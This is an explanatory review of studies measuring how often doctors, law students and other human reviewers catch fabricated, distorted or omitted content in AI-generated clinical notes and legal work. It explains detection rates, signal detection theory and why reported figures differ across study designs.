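# How often human reviewers catch plausible fabrications in AI-generated summaries

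## What counts as catching a fabrication, and how is it measured?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can summarise long files, but the summaries sometimes contain fabrications. A fabrication is a statement that the source documents do not support, even if it is true. Organisations that use these summaries usually rely on a person to catch fabrications before anyone acts on them. For example, a doctor signs a clinical note, a lawyer signs a court filing, and an officer approves a target package, which is the file of intelligence, legal and damage assessments used to decide on a strike. Researchers have used several methods to measure how well reviewers catch fabrications, and the resulting percentages do not all describe the same thing.

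### A summary and its source

Suppose that a doctor writes this note after an appointment:

> Mrs K., 71. Ankle swelling for three weeks. She thinks amlodipine, the blood-pressure tablet she started in January, is to blame. No chest pain. Allergic to penicillin (rash, 2009). Plan: halve amlodipine, test kidney function, see again in two weeks.

A language model summarises the note for a colleague:

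> Mrs K., 71, has had three weeks of ankle swelling caused by amlodipine, which she started in January. She has no chest pain or breathlessness. The plan is to halve the dose, test her kidney function and see her again in two weeks.

The breathlessness is a fabrication because nothing in the note concerns it. The addition looks natural because doctors often ask about breathlessness and swollen ankles together, and it matters because the combination can point to heart failure. To find the error, a reviewer has to check the whole note for anything about breathlessness. This takes seconds with five lines but much longer with three hundred pages. A reviewer can clear a statement by finding one supporting passage, but has to search the whole file to establish that no such passage exists.

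"Caused by amlodipine" is a distortion: the source addresses the point, but the summary changes it. Here the patient's guess has become a medical finding. A reviewer can find the relevant sentence quickly but then has to compare the wording, and someone who only checks that the tablet and the swelling appear together will miss the error. *FACTWASH* (2026), which examines what happens when an AI system rewrites a conversation as a stored memory, lists several changes of this type: a denial becomes an assertion, a condition or hedge disappears, or the reader can no longer tell who made the claim or when it held. Mrs K.'s summary leaves out both the hedge and the fact that the claim came from the patient.

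The penicillin allergy is an omission, something important in the source that the summary leaves out. Because nothing in the summary points to it, the reviewer has to read the note first, decide what a colleague would need, and then check that the summary includes it. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of a summarising tool in a hospital system, describes missing information as harder to detect than hallucinations (invented content).

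Studies differ on whether to separate fabrication from distortion. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted both as hallucinations, calling added content "extrinsic" and misrepresented content "intrinsic". *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counts distortions, which it calls inaccuracies, separately from hallucinations. In one of its inaccuracies, a summary described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker. Its hallucinations include follow-up appointments with specialists the original note never mentioned, which reviewers reported 11 times. A distorted sentence is unsupported as worded, so it meets the broad definition of a fabrication, but the distinction is worth keeping because finding each takes a different kind of search.

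### Plausible and implausible fabrications

A reader can catch some fabrications without opening the source. AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and found that two of the scribes had written physical examinations into the notes of telephone calls. In one call the clinician says that an examination is not possible, yet the note has an examination section describing the patient's rash. Anyone who knows the consultation was by telephone can tell that this section is wrong.

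A fabrication described in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* is much harder to catch. An AI-written summary of a simulated patient record referred to a decision to raise a diabetes medication because of worsening control, a common reason for doctors to raise it. A clinician identified the fabrication from the full record, which showed that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated 500 mg of metformin, and that the repeat blood test that might have shown worsening control had not yet happened. General knowledge doesn't help reviewers catch an error like this, and it may even hinder them, because the invented reason looks more ordinary the more they know about diabetes care.

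Plausibility also depends on the reader. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a model summarising a news article about the coming London mayoral election wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". A reader who followed British politics at the time would have spotted the error at once, but another reader would have had no reason to doubt the phrase.

Some fabrications happen to be true. Another model in the same work added the year 2016 to its summary of that article. The year was correct but did not appear in the article. Maynez and colleagues consider such additions acceptable if they are factual and improve the summary, but note that researchers disagree about this. *Factored Verification* (2023) applies a stricter rule, counting a claim as hallucinated if the supplied source does not support it, even if other sources could. Its example is a summary that attributes a transport policy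 to concern for sustainability when the source describes only how the policy was carried out. The strict rule suits a reviewer who vouches for a file by signing it, because a reviewer who wrongly believes a fact is in the evidence is mistaken about the evidence even when the fact is correct.

### Detection rate, false alarms and surviving errors

The detection rate is the share of the errors in a summary that a reviewer notices. If a summary contains eight errors and the reviewer marks six, the rate is 75%. Calculating it requires knowing the total number of errors, which nobody knows in ordinary work. A false alarm is a correct statement that a reviewer marks as wrong. A surviving error is an error still in the text after the reviewer has approved it. Surviving errors can include errors the reviewer missed, errors the reviewer noticed but left in, and new errors the reviewer introduced while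 correcting others.

It also matters whether a percentage refers to errors or to documents. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance of catching all the errors in a summary with three is one in eight. For such summaries, an article could accurately report either that the reviewer catches 50% of errors or that the reviewer catches every error in 12.5% of summaries.

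### Signal detection theory

A detection rate by itself is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who marked every sentence as wrong would catch every fabrication. Psychologists deal with this problem through signal detection theory, which they first used to study perception. Researchers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection.

In this theory, each statement in a summary gives the reader some degree of suspicion. Fabrications arouse more suspicion on average than supported statements do, but the two ranges overlap. The reader objects whenever suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion. Performance therefore depends on the reader's sensitivity, which is how far apart the two ranges lie, and on response bias, which is where the reader sets the criterion. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose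 this framework for human oversight of AI in general, arguing that oversight is effective only if people can reliably detect errors.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formula for sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the detection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(2%) is −2.05. A d′ of 0 means that the reader cannot tell fabrications from supported statements. The criterion's position, c, is the average of the z values for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, with the sign reversed. A positive c means that the reader is reluctant to object.

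If a reader catches 50% of fabrications and wrongly marks 10% of supported statements, d′ is 0 − (−1.28), or 1.28. If the same reader then becomes less willing to object, false alarms might fall to 2%. Sensitivity has not changed, so z(hit rate) must equal 1.28 − 2.05, or −0.77, and the hit rate falls to about 22%. The table applies both settings to an invented batch of 1,000 statements, 20 of them fabrications, assuming the reader corrects every fabrication noticed.

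| | Objects readily | Objects less readily |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 22% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| c | 0.64 | 1.41 |
| Fabrications caught | 10 | about 4 |
| Surviving errors | 10 | about 16 |
| Correct statements marked wrong | 98 | about 20 |

The second setting probably feels like an improvement to the reader using it. About 18% of the reader's objections are now justified, up from 9%, and the share of all statements judged correctly has risen from 89% to over 96%. But a reader who never objected to anything would judge 98% of statements correctly. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the proportion of correct responses, like the hit rate, depends on both sensitivity and bias.

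The distinction between sensitivity and response bias matters in practice because each problem needs a different remedy. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias. Remedies for a shifted criterion would fail if the inspectors had instead become less able to see the faults. The distinction matters even more for plausible fabrications, because without the source they arouse no more suspicion than the statements around them, and d′ is close to zero. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious without opening the source only moves the criterion, and so catches more fabrications but also raises a proportionate number of false alarms. Opening the source increases d′ by giving the reviewer a way to tell fabrications from accurate statements.

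d′ is independent of bias only if suspicion follows a normal curve, with the same spread, for both accurate and fabricated statements. An experiment that collects only yes-or-no answers cannot test this. Equal spread seems doubtful because some fabrications are blatant and others are undetectable on their face. In a small experiment, a reader who catches all five errors has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common remedy is to subtract half an error and enter 4.5 out of 5, but the resulting d′ depends a good deal on that correction.

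### Four study designs

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to seed a text with errors, which means adding them on purpose so that researchers know what there is to find. Seeding is also the easiest way to count false alarms, because researchers know which statements are sound. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments of this general kind. Participants validated information that an AI system had extracted, and the researchers analysed their performance with signal detection theory. Both the information participants received before the task and its presentation during the task significantly affected how well they found errors.

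Seeding fabrications makes a study less realistic. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 members of the American public nine questions each, with answers from language models. Three answers were genuine, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. Participants rated minor hallucinations as more accurate than major ones, which fits the argument about plausibility above, and participants with web search results rated both kinds as less accurate than participants without them did. But six of the nine answers were false, far more than users would tolerate from a working product, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). Participants also gave their ratings on a five-point scale, so the averages show which errors people believe more, but not what share they detect.

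A second design lets errors arise naturally and counts them before and after review. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents* used this design on notes that doctors had dictated to speech-recognition software, an older technology than language models. In 75 discharge summaries, the auditors counted 3,892 errors in the software's draft, 195 after a professional transcriptionist had worked on it, and 163 in the version the doctor signed. In 83 office notes, the counts were 2,513, 128 and 53. The doctors' review thus reduced errors by 16% in the discharge summaries and 59% in the office notes. These are net changes, so a doctor who removed 50 errors and introduced 18 would produce the same fall of 32 as one who removed 32 and introduced none. Still, a great advantage of this design is that it studies people doing their real work, which is uncommon. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large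 language models in healthcare*, reviewed 78 studies and classed only nine as real-world clinical integration.

Such an audit differs from a survey of what users noticed, though the two are easily confused. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them for omissions, hallucinations and other faults. Their evaluations show how many errors they noticed, but calculating a detection rate would also require an independent count of the errors in those notes.

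The third design gives people wrong advice on a matter of judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The suggested category was right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment is strong evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available contrary evidence.

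Judging advice is nevertheless a different task from checking a summary. A radiologist has no document that gives the right category, so they must form an opinion and weigh it against the machine's. Roughly one rating in five was wrong even when the suggestion was right, and deferring to an adviser can be reasonable under such uncertainty. A reviewer checking a summary can normally settle whether the source supports a statement by reading the source. The obstacle is the effort this takes. Failure to override a suggested mammogram rating is therefore weak evidence of how often someone would miss an invented sentence, although the same deference may well discourage a reviewer from reading the source.

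Finally, researchers can collect errors from finished work. Nahar and colleagues mention lawyers in New York and Texas who faced serious repercussions for citing court cases that a language model had invented. These fabrications got through in real work, with real stakes and deadlines. But researchers can't calculate a catch rate from such cases alone, because they don't include the fabrications that a colleague caught in time. They also leave out those that nobody has found yet, so the number of known cases is a minimum. Often, it isn't clear whether anyone reviewed the text at all.

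Averaging the percentages from these designs would be meaningless. A figure of 50% could mean that reviewers noticed half of the planted errors, that review halved the number of errors in a draft, or that doctors answered correctly in half of the cases where the machine's output was misleading. The mix of errors also varies. According to Fox and colleagues, omissions make up between 54% and 86% of the errors in published audits of AI scribes, but 23.1% in their own. If omissions are harder to find than other errors, equally careful reviewers will score differently on materials with different shares of omissions.

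Even the count of errors present depends on who counts them and what standard they apply. Fox and colleagues had two AI models examine each suspected error and told them to reject it wherever they could defend doing so. When they repeated the exercise on 1,295 suspected errors, changing only the instruction to a lenient one, the share that the models confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A physician reviewed nine suspected errors that the strict procedure had rejected, all rated important, and judged every one a genuine failure. This count is the denominator of a reviewer's detection rate, so changing the standard could change the rate substantially even if the reviewer did nothing differently.

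## How often do clinicians catch fabrications in AI-written notes and summaries?

### One fabrication in 50 discharge notes

An experiment at a hospital in Seoul comes closest to measuring a detection rate for fabrications in AI-written notes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that drafts emergency department discharge notes. Six emergency physicians worked through the same 50 past cases twice in a simulated record system. They first wrote every note themselves. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases in a new order. Median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

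Song and colleagues then audited the 50 drafts and found one fabrication, which they called a "confabulation". The draft recorded that staff had applied a splint and a dressing, though nobody had ordered or applied either. Five of the six physicians deleted the passage, and the one who left it in had the least experience. This fits the mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, where inexperienced readers followed wrong suggestions most often, though one physician is weak evidence of a pattern.

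Five of the six physicians (83%) removed the invented splint, but one error is too few to estimate how often physicians catch fabrications. If these six are representative of emergency physicians, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share who would remove this passage is 36% to 99.6%. Testing more physicians would narrow the interval, but it would still apply only to this error. Somebody has to order a splint and put it on, so a doctor who knows the case has a good chance of noticing that this never happened. The same physicians might well have missed the invented reason for a metformin increase described earlier, because the increase itself was real.

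The physicians also knew these cases unusually well, because each had recently read the record and written their own note, which did not mention a splint. In ordinary use, the AI draft comes first, and the doctor may never write their own note to compare it with.

Editing did not improve the notes in every respect. Three other emergency physicians, who did not know which text was which, rated correctness on a five-point scale. Their average ratings were 4.45 for the unedited drafts, 4.38 for the edited drafts and 4.20 for notes that physicians had written alone. The drop after editing is small, the raters agreed only loosely about correctness, and the difference was no longer significant when Song and colleagues used only each rater's first 50 cases. But a physician who deletes an invented splint can also delete or garble something true. The audit did not count these new errors because it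 covered only the unedited drafts.

The audit also found six omissions. Song and colleagues checked the notes that physicians had written without the model and found that 21 of 36 left out the same item. They conclude that the missing items were unimportant, which is reasonable, although doctors and models could also overlook the same important items. The comparison does not show how many of the six omissions the physicians fixed when they edited the drafts.

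Detection is hard to study because fabrications are uncommon. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced hallucinations in 2 of 100 clinical summaries and omissions in 25. At one hallucination per 50 summaries, researchers would need about 2,500 drafts to follow 50 naturally occurring fabrications through review, and someone would have to check every draft against the full record.

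### Hospital-course summaries at NYU Langone

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) compared texts after review rather than tracking individual errors through the review. They took 100 stays of four to eight days at NYU Langone Health in New York and compared two versions of the hospital course for each. The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened between admission and discharge. The patient's own clinicians had written one version, and a language model built into the hospital's record system had written the other.

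Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited the texts. For each patient, a resident spent ten minutes reviewing the record and then had three minutes to improve each version, without knowing whether it came from the AI or a clinician. The residents changed an average of 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text, measured in characters.

Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions in pairs. Two attendings judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. They judged how free each version was from confabulation, which in this study includes erroneous entries as well as invented ones. The attending saw no difference in 129 comparisons, favoured the clinicians' version in 52 (26%), usually by a slight margin, and favoured the AI version in 19 (9.5%). The attendings rated the AI versions clearly higher for completeness.

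A press report, Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, says attendings flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-originated drafts than in the clinicians' texts. The attendings were judging texts that residents had already corrected, so any faults they found were errors that remained after editing. That makes the result more relevant to human review, but it doesn't provide a detection rate, because nobody counted the errors before editing. Suppose an AI draft starts with six errors and a clinician's text with three, and residents remove two-thirds of the errors from each. Two errors remain in the AI draft and one in the clinician's text, although the residents were equally vigilant with both. If both texts instead start with three errors, and residents remove one from the AI draft and two from the clinician's text, the same numbers of errors remain, but the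 residents were much less vigilant with the AI draft.

Small and colleagues name automation bias as one possible explanation for the second pattern. They also name the prompt, the way the tool processed documents and the study's design, since its tight time limits may have let more errors through. Because the models of the time could take in only limited text, the tool worked from summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. The attendings attributed many of the confabulations to errors of sequence and awkward language. Newer models can read much longer records at once, so part of the difference may be due to a tool that hospitals no longer need.

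The lighter editing of the AI drafts is weak evidence of carelessness. The AI drafts averaged 282 words, so deleting a ten-word fabrication would change less than 4% of a typical draft. A resident could also rewrite half of a text for style without correcting a single error.

The attendings' verdicts may also be unreliable. Like the residents, they had only ten minutes with each record, so both could miss a fabrication that takes longer to disprove. Two attendings gave exactly the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the quality they were judging. They may also have recognised the AI's style and looked harder for fabrications in its summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, clinicians correctly identified summaries as human- or AI-written about 90% of the time.

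Small and colleagues describe their result as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The finished documents support this claim, since attendings rated the AI-drafted texts somewhat worse on confabulation than the clinicians' own after both had received the same short review. The comparison doesn't show whether the residents were worse at catching errors in the AI drafts.

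### AI scribes

In the University of California, Davis, pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reported hallucinations in 41 of 356 notes (11.5%). Physicians changed a median of 9% of the AI-generated words. These two figures are easy to misread together because they describe different sets of notes at different stages.

The physicians counted hallucinations in the drafts before correcting them. Each physician assessed notes from their own consultations, typically about four hours after the visit, and answered whether the draft contained made-up information. They gave nine of the 41 hallucinations one of the top two severity ratings, for errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The mistakes they reported included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a history of osteoporosis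 with no supporting evidence.

The 11.5% therefore depends on two unknown quantities, the share of drafts that contained a hallucination and the share of those that the physician recognised. Assuming no false alarms, the true share of drafts with a hallucination would be 23% if physicians recognised half of them and about 13% if they recognised nine in ten. The researchers suggest that future studies compare notes with recorded transcripts, which would help to determine both shares.

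The 9% comes from the scribe's vendor, which could supply editing data for only 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes. Physicians signed 143 of those 960 notes (14.9%) without changing a word. Editing varied widely, with one physician changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Physicians may still have read the notes they left unchanged, since they raised no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed. In *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital administration, Wang and Wang (2026) write that a low edit rate may reflect good drafts, superficial review or automation bias. They argue that a hospital can tell these apart only if it has specified who reviews which output and when.

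Surveys of users also don't show how many fabrications go unnoticed. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, including invented drug allergies, weights and blood pressures. The other 53% may have received drafts without hallucinations, or they may have overlooked the ones they received.

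Pure fabrications also seem more likely than other hallucinations to do harm if reviewers miss them, although the numbers are small. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, classified 19 hallucinations by type. It rated five of the six pure fabrications as major, meaning they affected diagnosis or management, compared with five of the other 13.

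### Dictated notes

A more encouraging figure comes from speech recognition, an older technology. In *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The numbers come from the audit of dictated notes introduced earlier, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). They are the shares of notes with at least one error that could plausibly affect a patient's care, directly or through billing or litigation. Two groups reviewed the notes, and most of the improvement came before a doctor saw them.

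| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor's review and signature | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists, whose job is to correct such drafts, reduced the number of these errors by 91%. The doctors then reduced the remaining errors by 49%. The fall from 63.6% to 7.8% combines both reviews, so it overstates the effect of a clinician's review alone. Hospitals that use AI scribes do not normally employ a transcriptionist to correct the draft before the doctor sees it.

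The doctors had a harder task because someone else had already removed the easier errors from the texts. Their review reduced total errors by only 29% but reduced important errors by more, so they seem to have focused on the medical content and let trivial wording go. Like the earlier counts from this study, these are net figures.

Where a recording was unintelligible, transcriptionists left a blank between question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The marks are easy to notice without the recording or medical knowledge, so some doctors very likely signed notes without looking at them. Other doctors clearly read theirs, since they added information to 59 notes and deleted some from 37.

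In Zhou and colleagues' study, even annotators working from a careful transcript of the recording missed many errors. Two annotators independently checked 33 notes against the transcript. Together they marked 329 errors, but both marked only 171 of them. Most of the 158 that one annotator missed were small changes to ordinary English words, but 32 involved clinical information. Most of the study's notes had only one annotator, so the true number of surviving errors is probably higher than the table shows.

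The result may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors in language-model text, because speech-recognition software makes different mistakes. It confuses words that sound alike, as in one signed note where "groin mass" became "grown mass". An attentive reader will find that phrase odd, whereas a mention of an invented splint looks normal.

### Checking from memory and checking from the record

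A doctor who reviews an AI scribe's note took part in the visit, in person or by phone, and can reject a description of an examination that never took place without checking the records. Failing to remember something is useful evidence because a doctor who had told a patient to start aspirin that morning would probably remember doing so.

A reviewer who knows the patient only from the file will find every statement in the summary new, whether it is true or false. Not recognising a statement is therefore no evidence that it is fabricated, and the reviewer can only check it against the file. The residents at NYU Langone were in this position, with ten minutes to learn about a stay of several days. The clinicians who wrote the competing version had treated the patient.

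Doctors lose the advantage of having seen the patient as their memory fades. In the dictation study, doctors signed half of the notes more than 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned them, and signed one after 146 days. After such delays, the doctor is not much better placed than any other reader to catch errors. Memory also helps less with omissions, because nothing on the page prompts the doctor to recall what is missing.

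Reading the source instead takes time. The clinicians in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* needed a median of just over seven minutes to read a record of ten consultations, and one record took 20 minutes. Other clinicians, who had the full record available, rated the summaries and reported 11 inaccuracies in the 70 AI summaries and 12 in the 70 that clinicians had written. Clinicians introduce errors too, then, but these totals too include only the inaccuracies that the raters noticed.

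*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a trial in which ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, used a tool that summarises a patient's earlier notes. One of them commented that the summary called a patient's aortic stenosis moderate when a cardiology note had assessed it as "severe". Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and its severity helps doctors decide whether to recommend replacing the valve, so opening the original note can affect a patient's treatment. The paper's discussion could be read as saying the reverse, but the physician's comment makes clear that the summary understated the disease.

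This is a distortion, in the terms used earlier. Both versions make medical sense, so expertise alone would not have exposed the mistake, and a doctor who had never met the patient could not have relied on memory. The physician caught it by comparing the summary with the cardiology note. In their written comments on 147 summaries, the physicians mentioned hallucinated or erroneous information five times and missing information 46 times. Nobody knows how many other altered words they missed. They also gave a favourable overall verdict to some of the summaries they criticised, which suggests that a user's thumbs-up is a poor record of the errors the user noticed.

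### Seeded errors

In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) planted errors in clinical notes to test language models, and asked two doctors to take the same test for comparison. The doctors read 569 of the notes, each of which was either correct or contained one error in the diagnosis, management, treatment, medication or infectious organism. They had to decide whether each note contained an error and, if so, identify the sentence.

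| | Correct verdict on the note | Correct sentence, or correctly found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% |

These percentages are accuracies, so they combine errors found with sound notes passed. In the full test set 51.3% of the notes contained an error. If the 569 notes had the same mix, the second column breaks down as follows:

accuracy = 0.513 × share of errors located + 0.487 × share of sound notes passed

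If Doctor 1 passed every error-free note, the doctor located (0.659 − 0.487) ÷ 0.513, or about 34%, of the errors. This is the minimum, because any false alarm would mean that more of the doctor's correct answers came from locating errors.

The upper limit comes from the difference between the two columns. In 13.7% of all notes, Doctor 1 correctly said there was an error but pointed to the wrong sentence. That is about 27% of the notes with errors, so Doctor 1 located the error in at most 73% of them. The same calculation gives a range of 35% to 91% for Doctor 2. A study that scored only whole documents would count the notes where Doctor 1 chose the wrong sentence as successes, but a reviewer who corrected the wrong sentence would leave the real error in place and might make a correct sentence wrong.

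The test differs from checking an AI summary because the doctors had no source to compare the notes with. They had to rely on medical knowledge and on contradictions within the text. In the notes that came from real hospital records, the people who planted the errors had to make each one conflict with at least two other passages, but a plausible fabrication fits the text around it. Errors were also more common in the test. About half of the notes contained one, whereas the Seoul audit found one fabrication in 50 drafts.

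*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* put 20 interpreter mistakes into scripted consultations to see whether two AI scribes would carry them into the notes. It did not test whether clinicians would catch the mistakes. Researchers could test review more directly by planting fabrications in AI summaries, giving clinicians the complete record and a realistic amount of time, and counting both the fabrications they caught and the accurate statements they wrongly rejected.

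### The range of results

| Design | Study | Reviewers and material | Result | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors followed through review | Song and colleagues | 6 physicians, 50 AI drafts, cases they had already written up | 5 of 6 removed the only fabrication | 83% for one error (95% interval 36% to 99.6%) |
| Natural errors counted before and after review | Zhou and colleagues | 144 physicians, 217 dictated notes, after transcriptionists | Clinically significant errors fell from 41 to 21 | 49% net reduction |
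| Edited texts compared | Small and colleagues | 10 residents as editors, 8 attendings as judges, 100 hospital stays | Clinicians' version freer of confabulation in 26% of comparisons, AI version in 9.5% | Not measurable |
| Users report errors in drafts | *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* | 31 physicians, 356 notes on their own consultations | Hallucinations noticed in 11.5% of drafts | Not measurable |
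| Users comment on summaries | *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* | 10 physicians, 147 summaries of earlier notes | 5 reports of hallucinated or erroneous information, 46 of missing information | Not measurable |
| Blind rating against the record | *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* | 7 clinicians, 70 simulated records | 11 inaccuracies noticed in AI summaries, 12 in clinicians' | Not measurable |
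| Seeded errors without a source | Ben Abacha and colleagues | 2 doctors, 569 notes | Correct sentence, or correctly found no error, in 65.9% and 66.8% of notes | Between 34% and 73% for one doctor, 35% and 91% for the other |

The usable figures for how many errors clinicians catch range from about a third to about nine in ten, mostly because the studies cannot estimate the rate precisely. Clinician review does not remove every error, since some survived it in Seoul, in New York and in the dictated notes, but the studies give no reason to think it is useless. The 83% figure comes from physicians who had just written up the same cases, and the 49% figure comes from doctors reviewing their own dictation. None of these studies provides a detection rate for clinicians reading an AI summary of an unfamiliar patient's long record.

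## How often do lawyers and other document checkers catch them?

Lawyers often have to check documents about events they did not witness, using only the file. Their task is therefore harder than that of a doctor reviewing a note on their own patient, and their performance is a better guide to how an approver would do. None of the legal studies below gives a detection rate for practising lawyers. The strongest, a randomised trial with law students, counted only the errors left in finished work. The rest of the legal evidence comes from one lecturer's inspection of his students' assignments, a survey, interviews and court records. Researchers have measured detection rates among medical journal referees, but those referees read papers written by people.

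### Invented cases and misdescribed cases

Legal arguments rely heavily on citations to earlier cases. A language model can invent a case, or it can cite a real case for a point it does not support. A lawyer can expose an invented case in about a minute by looking it up, because legal databases index court decisions by name and number. Few other fabrications are so easy to disprove. A misdescribed case takes longer to expose because the lawyer has to read enough of the decision to know what the court decided.

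Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States, representing defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. One described how the AI tools in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis might handle a question about whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool answers that the state's courts are split and cites a real case as accepting the defence under certain conditions, but anyone who reads the case finds that it does not do so. Another interviewee had asked about the standard for ordering a mistrial. The tool produced a decision about a defendant whose first trial had ended in a mistrial, but the decision concerned a later trial and didn't deal with the question.

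These stories cover only errors that lawyers caught, so they can't show how many the same lawyers missed. They are consistent with direct tests of such products. *Legal RAG Hallucinations* found that the commercial research tools it tested each hallucinated more than 17% of the time, even though they retrieve real legal documents before answering. Those were older versions, and current tools may do better.

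### The AI-Powered Lawyering trial

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 127 upper-level law students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. The students worked on six realistic assignments, including writing a persuasive letter, analysing a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. They used either no AI or one of two AI tools. One was o1-preview, a general-purpose OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves legal sources, bases its answers on them and lets users check the answers against them.

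LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) reports that quality rose in four of the six assignments, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Students also finished five of the six assignments sooner with the tools. The work improved mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence that either tool made it more accurate was mixed, though o1-preview did improve accuracy on an assignment that asked students to analyse a single document supplied to them. That assignment is the closest of the six to summarising a file.

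The students' finished work contained 11 hallucinations when they used o1-preview and three when they used Vincent AI. Students who used no AI produced roughly as many as those who used Vincent AI, so people evidently put a few unsupported statements into legal work on their own. Some of the 11 may therefore have come from the students.

These are only the hallucinations that remained in the finished assignments, so the detection rate depends on how many the tools produced. Suppose that all 11 hallucinations came from o1-preview. The students caught none if its output contained only those 11, but 90% if it contained 110. Work done with Vincent AI may have had only three because the tool hallucinated less or because its links to sources helped students catch more. Calculating a rate would require saving everything the tools wrote for the students and checking it for hallucinations.

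The difference between the tools is also less certain than it looks. If every student completed all six assignments and each condition covered a third of them, there were about 254 assignments per condition. That is one hallucination for every 23 assignments with o1-preview and one for every 85 with Vincent AI. But even if the two tools were equally likely to leave hallucinations in finished work, 14 hallucinations would split at least as unevenly as 11 to three about 6% of the time. This calculation assumes the hallucinations were independent, so the evidence is weaker if several came from the same student.

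It is hard to say whether practising lawyers would leave more hallucinations or fewer. They know more law and can lose their licence over a false filing, but they also have a full caseload and may trust a tool they use every day.

### Verification drift

Law students can leave AI errors in their work even after being taught to check for them. *Borderline Disaster* (Alimardani, 2025) examines an assignment at the University of Wollongong in Australia, in which students wrote a submission to the government about self-driving vehicles. They could use generative AI if they supported its content with credible sources and reflected on how they had used it. They had practised verifying AI output in class and received feedback. Of the 72 students on the course, 28 let Alimardani study their assignments.

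Alimardani found that "a notable portion" of the students had included fabricated or inaccurate information from an AI system. The phrase could describe seven students or 20, so it gives little idea of the rate. His examples in the legal magazine LSJ are more informative. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine in ten cars from urban areas. The source made this claim about a mid-sized European city that combined shared self-driving taxis with high-capacity public transport, and the student's version distorts it by omitting those conditions. Another student wrote that self-driving haul trucks had moved more than five billion tons of material in 2021–22. The source gave the tonnage but not that period, so the date was fabricated.

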